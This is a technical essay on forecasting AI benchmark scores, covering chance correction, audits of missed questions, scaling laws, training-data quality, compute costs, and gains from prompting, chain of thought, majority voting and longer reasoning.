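A pass@10 of 94% on GPQA Diamond could therefore come from pure guessing. A union of ten models has the same flaw, although guessing raises its score less when the models favour the same wrong option. Epoch AI limits its argument to benchmarks where guessing earns about 0%, and *INFUSER* (2026), a study of self-training, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results for the same reason. With enough attempts, a model can also guess some short open answers, such as a year or a small whole number.

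A forecaster can subtract chance in the same way as for a single score:

corrected pass@k = (pass@k − G)/(1 − G), with G = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k.

This correction works tolerably for two attempts and badly for ten. It lowers a pass@10 of 97% on four-option questions to 47%. With 198 questions, the 97% has a standard error of 1.2 points, which the correction inflates to more than 20. The correction also assumes that guesses are independent across attempts. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong option gains less from repeated guessing, so the formula subtracts too much.

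*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a question as solved only if a given share of the attempts succeed. On a four-option test with 20 attempts, a blind guesser has a 10% chance of getting at least eight right but only a 0.4% chance of getting at least eleven. The stricter threshold removes nearly all lucky guesses, but it also removes questions that the model has only begun to solve, which are the ones a forecaster most wants to find.

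Another correction counts an answer only if the reasoning behind it is sound. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure as CoT-Pass@K and used a second model to judge the reasoning. A base model often catches up with its reinforcement-trained version under plain pass@k once both get many attempts. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained version stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Wen and colleagues took this as evidence that many of the base model's successes were lucky.

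The judge is the weak point. Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 correct mathematics solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the final answer unchanged. Three judge models accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones. A forecaster who wants this correction should have a specialist read the reasoning.

The most dependable fix is to remove the answer options. Taşaltı and colleagues did this with 166 Portuguese exam questions, after checkers had confirmed that each made sense without its options and had a single answer. This gives a cleaner measure of how much a model can produce on its own, though it isn't a score on the original benchmark. On HLE, a forecaster can leave out the 24% of questions that are multiple choice.

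### Weak subjects and hard questions

A breakdown by subject can show whether the misses are concentrated in a few areas that a developer could target. If a subject makes up a share *w* of the questions, raising its score from *a* to *b* adds *w*(*b* − *a*) to the total. Suppose a model scores 60% in a subject with 4% of the questions and about 90% elsewhere. Closing that gap would add about 1.2 points to the total. Extra training data on weak subjects can therefore raise the total much only if those subjects together make up a large share of the questions.

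Paquin and Jain used the results of 1,000 open models on MMLU to estimate how hard each question was. They found that subject accounted for only about 14% of the variation in difficulty, so most of the variation is among questions within the same subject. A subject with few questions can also look weak by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 20 questions has a standard error of nine percentage points, and in a list of 57 subjects a few scores will fall well below the model's true accuracy. A faulty answer key can also make a subject look weak, as it did in MMLU's virology section.

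Splitting the questions by how many other models answer them correctly is often more informative. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a knowledge benchmark, labels a question easy if more than 80% of models get it right and very hard if fewer than 20% do. When the best model misses an easy question, it probably slipped or misread the question, and the next model may well get it right. If most of the best model's misses are very hard questions spread over every subject, no targeted fix will correct them quickly.

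Questions that every model misses should be checked before anyone calls them hard, though unanimous failure is only weak evidence that the answer key is wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports 107 such questions from tests of twelve models on medical questions. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. In another, the models all choose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer is to check the pulse. The paper treats agreement on an answer that differs from the key as a sign that the question may be defective, though no clinician has reviewed these questions. For WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues examined 237 facts with at least one question that four leading models all failed, and discarded 43 of those facts as low quality.

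### Auditing 100 missed questions

A forecaster can combine these checks in a small audit. It needs a few specialists and access to the best eligible model, which runs under the same tool and effort rules as in the forecast question.

1. **Draw the sample.** Choose 100 questions at random from all those the model missed. Picking the most interesting ones would make the shares meaningless.
2. **Recover lost answers.** Look for refusals, answers cut off by the length limit, and correct answers that the grader rejected.
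3. **Check the key.** Have a specialist answer each question without seeing the key or the model's answer, then compare all three. Give extra time to questions where several models agree on an answer that differs from the key.
4. **Repeat the question.** Collect 20 new answers and record how often the model is right. Frequent success on an open question points to a slip rather than a missing fact.
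5. **Reword it.** Restate the question more plainly without adding hints. If the model now answers correctly most of the time, it probably misread the original.
6. **Test the facts separately.** List the facts that the answer depends on and ask for each one directly, then with text from around it in a source. A fact that appears only with the text is stored but not recalled. One that never appears was probably never stored.
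7. **Classify the rest.** If the model has every fact and still fails, count a reasoning slip. Two people should classify each miss separately and then settle their disagreements.

Step 4 takes 2,000 answers, somewhat fewer than a full run of HLE, which cost about $2,200 for Claude Fable 5. The specialists' time will probably cost more than the answers.

Models will miss some questions for two reasons, such as a missing fact and a faulty calculation. The auditors should record both, because fixing only one won't correct the answer. For the totals, they can count such a question under the cause that is harder to fix.

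Multiplying each share by the gap between the current score and 100% converts the counts into points. At 54.8% on HLE, each of the 100 misses represents 0.45 points. The counts below are invented to show the calculation.

| Cause | Misses out of 100 | Points on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty key | 45 | 20.3 |
| Fact never stored | 20 | 9.0 |
| Reasoning slip | 17 | 7.7 |
| Fact stored but not recalled | 10 | 4.5 |
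| Misread question | 5 | 2.3 |
| Answer lost in testing | 3 | 1.4 |

The first row implies a ceiling of about 80%, which the forecaster can compare with other estimates. With HLE's working range of 72% to 84%, faulty keys would account for 35 to 62 of the 100 misses. A count far below 35 or far above 62 would be a reason to recheck both the audit and the ceiling estimate.

Unless the rules allow web search, gaining the nine points for facts the model never stored depends mostly on whether a developer releases a model with more knowledge before the deadline. The last four rows add up to about 16 points, which is the most that better reasoning, recall and testing could add without storing more facts. A forecast should include only part of those 16 points, because no method fixes every error it targets and the best model already uses some of the methods.

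A sample of 100 also leaves wide margins of error. The count of 17 reasoning slips has a 95% range of roughly 10 to 24, or 4 to 11 points on HLE. That is precise enough to tell whether faulty answer keys or reasoning slips dominate a test, but too rough to rank two causes with similar counts. The audit also goes out of date when a new model gets the top score, because that model will have fixed the easier errors first, leaving faulty keys and missing facts as a larger share of the remaining misses.

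## Estimating gains from scale and training data

In the invented HLE audit, the model loses nine points because it never stored the facts it needed. Without web search, only more training can recover those points. Developers can get a model to store more facts by adding parameters, adding training text or choosing better text, and these changes usually improve its reasoning too. The gains are slow because a developer has to commit to a training run months before seeing a score.

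### The loss law

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). For a model with N parameters that has trained on D tokens, researchers usually describe it as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text, since nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is from having too little text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fitted the formula to more than 400 models and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

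DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as it had used for its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on almost five times as much text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from size | Loss from text | Total loss | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 67.5% |

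Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Adding infinitely many parameters would have lowered its loss by only 0.052, while more text could have lowered it by up to 0.251. Correcting the balance between size and text added 7.5 points on MMLU without using more training compute.

In 2022, a forecaster could have spotted the gain available from more training data by dividing a model's training tokens by its parameters. The best ratio for a fixed training budget was about 20, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Developers have since gone far past 20, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than an equally capable larger one. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,000 per parameter. Fixing undertraining is therefore no longer an easy gain for any leading developer.

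The law also predicts how much further compute reduces the loss. Training takes roughly 6ND operations. If a developer always splits this compute, C, optimally between model size and training data, the reducible loss (the part above E) shrinks in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)). With the constants above, the exponent is −0.154, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed the data and found different constants, but they give a similar figure of 34%.

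### Why a lower loss doesn't determine a benchmark score

Pretraining loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with medicine. A model can get better at predicting ordinary sentences without learning the facts a benchmark asks about. It can also learn in post-training to make better use of the facts it already knows, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI recently made this easier to check by publishing the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's loss curve and compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loss and index figures below come from that comparison, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports it. The SimpleQA scores come from OpenAI.

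| Model | Loss | Capability index | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 38% |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 47% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 49% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 62.5% |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but the index rises by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 because OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

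In the SimpleQA column, which measures recall, GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, beat o3 by more than 13 points despite having a lower index. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.5 scored lower, with about 71% to o3's 83%. Better pretraining therefore helps most on tests of obscure facts, and a single conversion from loss to points will be inaccurate for one kind of test or the other.

Pretraining loss has recently begun to fall much faster. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year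 after that, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data to confirm that returns to pretraining have not run out.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this, but notes that the held-out sample is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute. Whatever explains the curve's shape, loss measured on code is weak evidence of how well a model knows anatomy or law.

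Converting the new rate directly into benchmark points would also overestimate annual gains. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its index is 10 points higher. At that ratio, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would raise the index by 56 points a year, four times the actual trend of 14.

### How much a model can store

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) directly measured how much knowledge models store by training them on invented facts whose information content was known exactly. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of many designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks.

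*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. The researchers trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memorising. On real text, their models memorised until they reached capacity and then began to generalise, which reduced the memorisation of individual passages. The largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

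*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they know, cites a less optimistic calculation that memorising all of Wikidata would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. This doesn't contradict the 7-billion figure, because Wikidata holds over a billion statements, many of them far more obscure than anything in a textbook. But it suggests that larger models can keep scoring higher on a test of obscure facts long after they are large enough to memorise an encyclopaedia.

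Developers can increase how much knowledge a model can store without a matching increase in computation. A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, a model with 32 groups used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its capacity fell only by a factor of 1.3. It could therefore store almost nine times as much as a model that does the same computation per token but uses all its parameters. Compressing parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Serving a heavily compressed version of a model could therefore reduce its recall.

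### Rare facts

Few facts on the open web appear 1,000 times. When each fact appeared 100 times in training, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only about 1 bit per parameter, so a model can have plenty of free capacity and still miss a fact that is too rare in its training data.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng et al., 2023) found the same dependence in real training data. For each trivia question, the paper counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Popular facts might be easier for other reasons, so the paper also retrained a model without the documents relevant to some questions, and the model's accuracy on those questions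 fell.

They extrapolated from models of that time and calculated that a model would need about 10^18 parameters to do well on the rarest questions. That was far too pessimistic for facts in Wikipedia. In the test described earlier, Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the tested facts, even those from the least-visited pages, though a page with few visitors may still describe something that many other documents mention.

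When auditing missed questions, a forecaster can take each fact the model never stored and search an open web corpus for documents that contain both the subject and the answer. The next large model will probably learn a fact that appears in thousands of these documents. If there are only three, a tenfold larger run on similar text may not help, and the developer would need to find new sources or add paraphrases of those three.

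### Choosing and rewriting the text

Most web pages teach a model very little. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their facts with junk text, which made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. When each fact appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of about 20, even though the useful text had not changed. Adding a special token at the start of the useful text reduced the loss to about a factor of two.

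Filtering addresses the same problem by removing the junk. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model grade about 460,000 web pages for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, and kept only pages above a threshold. This left 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens, a dataset they called FineWeb-Edu. They then trained two models of just under 2 billion parameters, one on 350 billion tokens of unfiltered text and the other on 350 billion tokens of filtered text. The first scored 33% on MMLU and the second 37%. Corrected for guessing, those scores are 11% and 16%.

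*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared datasets at a larger scale, keeping the model and training code fixed. The best method was a simple classifier that kept about a tenth of the pages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens from the resulting dataset, DCLM, scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points more than the previous best model with openly available data, while using 40% less compute. The classifier's examples of good text came from instruction-following data and a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with questions and answers rather than extra knowledge.

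Both filters discard around 90% of the text, which leaves enough for a short training run, but a run of 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat the remainder many times. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA, addressed this by combining several classifiers and using a language model to rewrite pages, for example as cleaner prose or as questions and answers. In tests with 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens, its best subset beat DCLM by 5.6 points on MMLU. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from the new dataset, scored five points higher than Llama 3.1 8B. The gain therefore persisted in a run of realistic length, although the second comparison is between models from different developers, which differ in more than their training data.

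A larger set of controlled experiments suggests that rewritten text works best as a supplement to ordinary web text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 small models. With a large data budget, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text. These speedups are for reaching a given loss, so they don't translate directly into MMLU points.

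The best evidence from a very large model concerns recall. For Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, the developer Moonshot AI compared three ways of using the same encyclopaedic text and measured SimpleQA accuracy with an early version of the model:

| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

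Total exposure was about the same in each case, so the five-point gain came from varied wording. This fits the finding that models recall facts best in wording close to the source. Varied wording also helps with facts that appear in only a few documents, though a rewrite can't add facts missing from its source.

These results don't justify adding five points to a forecast of the record score. The leading developers have filtered their data for years and most of them probably rewrite some of it, so their next improvement starts from much better data than the raw web. A model that scores 90% on MMLU also has less to gain than one that scores 60%. It's safer to count better data as part of the yearly efficiency gain below, and to add something separately only when a developer announces a large new source of text on the benchmark's subject.

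### Whether the text is running out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expect developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. In the 2022 version, they expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, but they revised this after evidence that filtered web pages could replace books and edited articles, and that training models on the same text several times could be useful.

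Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the 300-trillion-token stock of text. If developers increase parameters and text in the same proportion, compute grows with the square of the amount of text, so the full stock would allow nearly 70 times as much compute as a well-balanced run on 36 trillion tokens. A general shortage of text is therefore unlikely to determine scores in the next year.

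The 300 trillion already includes an allowance for repetition, so multiplying it again would count repetition twice. The allowance rests largely on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), which trained models with up to 9 billion parameters. It found that up to four passes through the same text were almost as good as new text, but that the value of further passes eventually fell to zero. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reached the same loss with about a fifth of the data by regularising more strongly (penalising large parameters) and combining several models. However, that work used 200 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the data in a current run, so the factor of five may not carry over.

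Text containing specialist knowledge may run short well before text in general does. Most of the 264 trillion unused tokens come from pages that today's filters would reject, and few of those pages are likely to cover specialist topics such as hummingbird anatomy. More text could therefore keep lowering the loss while raising HLE scores very little.

### The cost of ten times more compute

Money and chips limit scale more than text does. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites estimates by Josh You of Epoch AI that a pretraining run of 10^27 operations in 2025 would have needed at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of that year. The run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute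 than GPT-4.5.

Falling hardware prices make larger models affordable only slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget would wait almost nine years for a tenfold increase. Getting it sooner requires spending more, and You considered even a hundredfold larger model every three years ambitious, since computing capacity would have to grow about fivefold each year.

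### Getting more from the same compute

Developers also find ways to reach the same capability with less compute, through better data, model designs and training methods. Researchers often combine both kinds of progress into a measure called effective compute, the amount of compute that older methods would need to match a new model.

Ho and colleagues estimated the efficiency gain by comparing each model's capability on their common benchmark scale with the compute used to train it. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. An earlier study, also led by Ho, had estimated a fall of about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023.

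MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It tracks the model that reached each capability level with the least compute, and finds that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match them with much less compute for that reason alone. Forecasters of record scores should use the lower estimates in any case, because the compute needed to match last year's best model is a poor guide to how far this year's best will get.

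Anthropic's recent disclosures support the view that efficiency now matters more than size. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's compute. If estimates for recent models are too high, studies that rely on them will attribute too much of the progress to compute, and the efficiency gain could be more than sixfold.

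The yearly rate is hard to extrapolate for two reasons. First, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones, so part of the apparent efficiency gain exists only because developers also scaled up. Second, researchers need compute to test new ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include this dependence when they model how long a task AI agents can complete, and in their model a compute slowdown also slows algorithmic progress. A forecast that combines slow compute growth with fast efficiency growth therefore needs a justification, such as AI systems doing more of the research.

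Like the index trend, the sixfold rate probably overstates progress in recall, because it comes from a similar mix of benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also found stable curves for GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which is another reason for caution. For SimpleQA, a rate well below threefold may be more realistic.

### Pricing scale and data

The calculation starts with the expected growth in effective compute. If training compute grows by a factor g each year, efficiency grows by a factor h, and the deadline is t years away, the number of tenfold increases is

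T = t × (log₁₀ g + log₁₀ h).

For HLE and a deadline of 30 June 2027, t is about two-thirds of a year, counted from the autumn 2026 record of 54.8%. The threefold efficiency estimate is the better choice for h because it mainly covers pretraining. The sixfold estimate also includes progress in post-training, so a forecaster who estimates the gains from better reasoning separately would count them twice by using it.

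The next step is to convert T into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models without reasoning training gained about 6 index points a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute for frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. With efficiency also improving threefold a year, effective compute grew about 13.5-fold a year, or 1.13 tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase was therefore worth roughly 5.3 index points.

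The fitted curve for HLE then converts index points into a score. With a ceiling of 84%, the two pairs of models from the trend forecast give slopes of 0.141 and 0.075 per index point.

| Growth in training compute | Tenfold increases by the deadline | Index points | HLE gain, lower slope | HLE gain, higher slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Twofold a year | 0.52 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
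| 4.5-fold a year | 0.75 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 9.7 |

Anthropic's figures make the first row plausible, since frontier models improved in 2026 without enormous training runs. The fall in OpenAI's loss is a reason to take the last row seriously too, or even something beyond it. Weighting the rows 40%, 40% and 20%, and averaging the two slopes in each, gives an expected gain of 5.0 points.

That figure assumes that someone releases such a model and that Scale Labs tests it in time. If the chance of an eligible result by June is 80%, scale and data contribute 4.0 points to the forecast. For a model already in training, the developer's past releases are the best guide to that chance. A training run that hasn't started by early 2027 is unlikely to produce an eligible result.

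## Estimating gains from prompting, reasoning and retrieval

Developers and testers can also raise a score without training a new base model by rewording the prompt, letting the model reason for longer, taking a vote among several answers or giving the model a search engine. These methods target reasoning slips, failed recall, misread questions and lost answers, which together lowered the score by about 16 points in the invented HLE audit. Most of the methods are so inexpensive that the leading developers already use them, so a forecaster has to work out how much of each gain the current record score already includes.

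### Prompt wording and worked examples

Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, and it can help when a model misreads questions or the grader fails to recognise correct answers. In the second case, the gain can be very large. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model grade-school mathematics problems with one worked example in the prompt. It scored 3.0% when a simple rule searched its output for an answer in the dataset's own format. When they instead asked the model to state its final answer as a single number, it scored 86.9%. A test with such a fault won't produce a record score, so forecasters should expect a gain this large only where a published score looks suspiciously low.

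Sensible prompts now produce similar scores. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of telling models to think step by step on GPQA Diamond and found that the wording hardly mattered.

Few-shot examples raised GPT-3's MMLU score by six points in 2020, but they can hurt models that already reason well. Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, solved 83.8% of grade-school maths problems without examples. With worked examples from the dataset, it solved at most 74.2%, whether given one example or sixteen. Llama 3.1 8B, which is not specialised in mathematics, improved from 67.3% without examples to as much as 80.3% with them.

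Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract a strong model by making it copy someone else's style and format. Their results fit this explanation, because Mathstral lost very little when the examples were solutions it had written itself. They tested only small models on school mathematics, so Mathstral's loss can't be used to predict how examples would affect a leading model on HLE.

### Chain of thought

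When a model writes out its reasoning, it can work out intermediate results before answering. This should help with questions that take several steps but do little for questions that need a single fact.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 conference papers. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

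They also ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought raised every model's MMLU score, by 0.2 to 5.1 points and by 3.2 on average. They then used an equals sign in the question or the model's response as a rough indicator that the question involved mathematics. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain. For GPT-4o, which gained 4.1 points, the other questions may have contributed as little as 0.2 points.

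Their GPQA results are much less useful. All 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored between 18% and 28% with either prompt, which is about chance. Meincke and colleagues provide better evidence because they asked each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions 25 times per prompt. Telling models to "think step by step" rather than answer immediately raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average score by 13.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 11.7. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant.

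The gains from asking models to reason look much smaller against a realistic baseline. Many of the models wrote out some reasoning without being asked, and asking for it made little difference. Models trained to reason had even less to gain. The instruction raised scores by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 3.3, and made responses take 20% to 80% longer.

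An average can also hide new mistakes. With chain of thought, the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 trials fell by 17.2 percentage points, because the extra reasoning sometimes caused errors on questions it otherwise got right.

### Majority voting

In a majority vote, the tester samples several answers and submits the most common one. This corrects occasional errors but makes consistent ones more frequent. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote among 15 samples will be right 79% of the time. If the model picks the right answer 40% of the time, the vote will be right 21% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, voting would not change the average score.

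Voting works much better when wrong answers are scattered. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no two of its wrong answers agree, the right answer will win a vote among 15 samples about 96% of the time. Wrong answers to mathematics problems are often scattered, which helps explain why voting added almost 17 points to Minerva's MATH score.

Factual questions benefit much less. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested voting among up to 15 answers to each SimpleQA question. Voting didn't change o3-mini's score, but it raised GPT-5-mini's by about one point and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by four. All the models gave fewer false answers, mostly because "I don't know" won the vote more often, which doesn't raise accuracy.

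Voting adds nothing on the sample HLE question, because its rules don't allow the tester to use it. On questions that allow voting, it may be the only easy method not yet included in the record score.

### Medprompt and the end of its advantage

In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, combined examples, chain of thought and voting in a method called Medprompt. They developed it at Microsoft for medical exams, including MedQA, which has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each exam question, Medprompt does the following:

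1. It finds the most similar questions in a separate training set.
2. It puts them in the prompt as worked examples, with explanations that GPT-4 wrote itself. Explanations that led to a wrong answer are left out.
3. It has GPT-4 reason through the exam question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and takes a majority vote. Shuffling the options reduces the effect of any preference for a particular position.

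Medprompt raised GPT-4's MedQA score by about nine points to 90.2%, the first score above 90%. With it, GPT-4 beat Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained specifically on medical questions. The researchers had set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions than on the rest, so they hadn't just tuned the prompt to the test. In early 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have counted several points from Medprompt as an easy gain on any similar exam where nobody had tried it.

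OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama et al., 2024) reports that the model scored 96.0% on MedQA without worked examples or voting. OpenAI had trained it to do the kind of reasoning that Medprompt had prompted GPT-4 to do. Five worked examples now lowered the score, and a custom prompt added very little. Voting was the only component that still helped on every benchmark.

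Contamination probably doesn't explain the result. Nori and colleagues also tested the models on 275 questions from a Japanese medical licensing exam held after o1-preview's training data ended. O1-preview scored 98.2%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. However, GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored higher on MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, by 95.8% to 93.6%.

A forecaster who added Medprompt's nine points to o1-preview's score would get an impossible 105%. If the new model scored 70% on a harder exam, the same mistake would give a believable 79%. To avoid it, the forecaster should check how the tester ran the record-holding model and look for results from a similar model with and without the technique. The old gain is no longer available if the developer has trained the model to do the same thing unprompted.

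Cost rarely prevents companies from using these methods. On MedQA, GPT-4o with a few examples in the prompt scored 88% for about $5. GPT-4o with Medprompt reached 92% for about $50, and a vote among five o1-preview answers reached 96% for about $500. Even $500 is very little for a company that wants a record score.

### Longer thinking on questions of fact

Reasoning training can reduce slips and help a model recall facts it has stored. Today's record scores already include the large gain from this training, so the forecaster needs to know whether even longer thinking would raise them further.

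A little thinking helps a lot on factual questions. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5's score rose from 20.1% with minimal thinking to 41.4% with low effort on SimpleQA, and from 14.6% to 64.9% on FRAMES. Each FRAMES question requires combining several facts. For example, one asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

Part of that increase came from GPT-5 answering more questions. The prompt told it to answer only when it was sure, and with minimal thinking it declined 55% of the SimpleQA questions. It was also right more often when it did answer, 45% of the time with minimal thinking and 74% with low effort. This fits the earlier finding that thinking recovers about half of the facts that models have stored but can't recall directly.

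Further reasoning added much less. Most of the 14 models tested showed no consistent improvement on three tests of factual knowledge when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, then nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over six points on SimpleQA when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the lower limit had cut their reasoning short. Doubling the limit to 2,048 tokens didn't help.

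Longer thinking often produced more false answers. The share of SimpleQA questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, the share rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. In one example, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure it's 2005", with invented supporting details. Grok-3 mini and a small DeepSeek model gave fewer false answers after longer thinking, but mostly because they declined more questions.

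Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why thinking has limits. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers, and the model's parameters contain *I* bits of information about which is right. However long it thinks, and however many answers the tester samples,

accuracy ≤ (I + 1)/log₂ m.

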